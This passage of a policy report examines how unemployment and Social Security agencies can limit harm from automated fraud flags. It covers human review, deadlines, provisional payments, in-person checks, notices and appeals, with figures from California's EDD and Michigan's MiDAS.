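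Some false positives have simple, fixable causes. EDD found that many applicants were entering their birth date with the day before the month, as people do in much of the world. It changed the online form, which was probably one of the cheapest improvements any of the three agencies made, and both the mistakes and the resulting delays fell.

Adding a human reviewer helps, but many findings are still wrong. Michigan reversed 44 percent of the findings that involved an investigator, compared with 85 percent of those the computer made alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The investigators' findings failed partly because they used the same averaged wages as the computer. A reviewer needs new evidence, such as a week-by-week pay record, and the authority to overrule the computer.

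Deadlines should apply to the agency as well as the claimant. Social Security's three-day limit kept claimants from waiting indefinitely for the software, whereas California's EDD had no deadline for restarting payments. An agency could automatically release a held claim if it has found no specific problem by a set date. None of the three cases tested this, and the agency would need enough staff to review the riskiest claims in time.

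**Paying people during review** reduces the harm of a slow decision. In July 2021 EDD began paying people while they waited for eligibility interviews, because the interviews took so long to schedule. The Legislative Analyst's Office does not report how much of this money went to people who later proved ineligible. The office suggested provisional payments for people whose identity documents EDD had not yet processed.

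Paying during a review is safer when the agency knows who the claimant is and doubts only whether they qualify, because a thief using a stolen identity can disappear with the first payment. A smaller initial payment would limit that loss, but these cases provide no evidence on how well it works.

**In-person checks** help people who cannot pass one online or by phone, if they can reach an office. Social Security sent flagged claimants to its offices. It also required a visit from people who wanted to change their bank details but could not get a one-time code online. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, worried that the bank-details rule would send millions of people to offices that many would struggle to reach. An agency that requires visits should offer home appointments or let a local library or post office check documents.

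A **notice** has to reach the claimant and explain the problem. The federal district court in Michigan found that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people that the agency suspected them of fraud. A claimant cannot supply the right evidence without knowing which week, employer or payment is in doubt. Since 2021, California law has required EDD to tell workers how to correct an error before disqualifying them for it.

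Appeals can correct mistakes only if the system can handle the caseload. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, while the state was still using MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, according to FOX 17 (2016). Appeals also don't reach most of the people they could help. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost all because identity documents had not arrived or staff had not processed them in time. Each of its field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail.

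Only about 200,000 of those claimants appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78 percent of their cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest was probably lower. But if one in ten of the rest was eligible, about 320,000 of them went without benefits they were owed, about twice as many as won on appeal.
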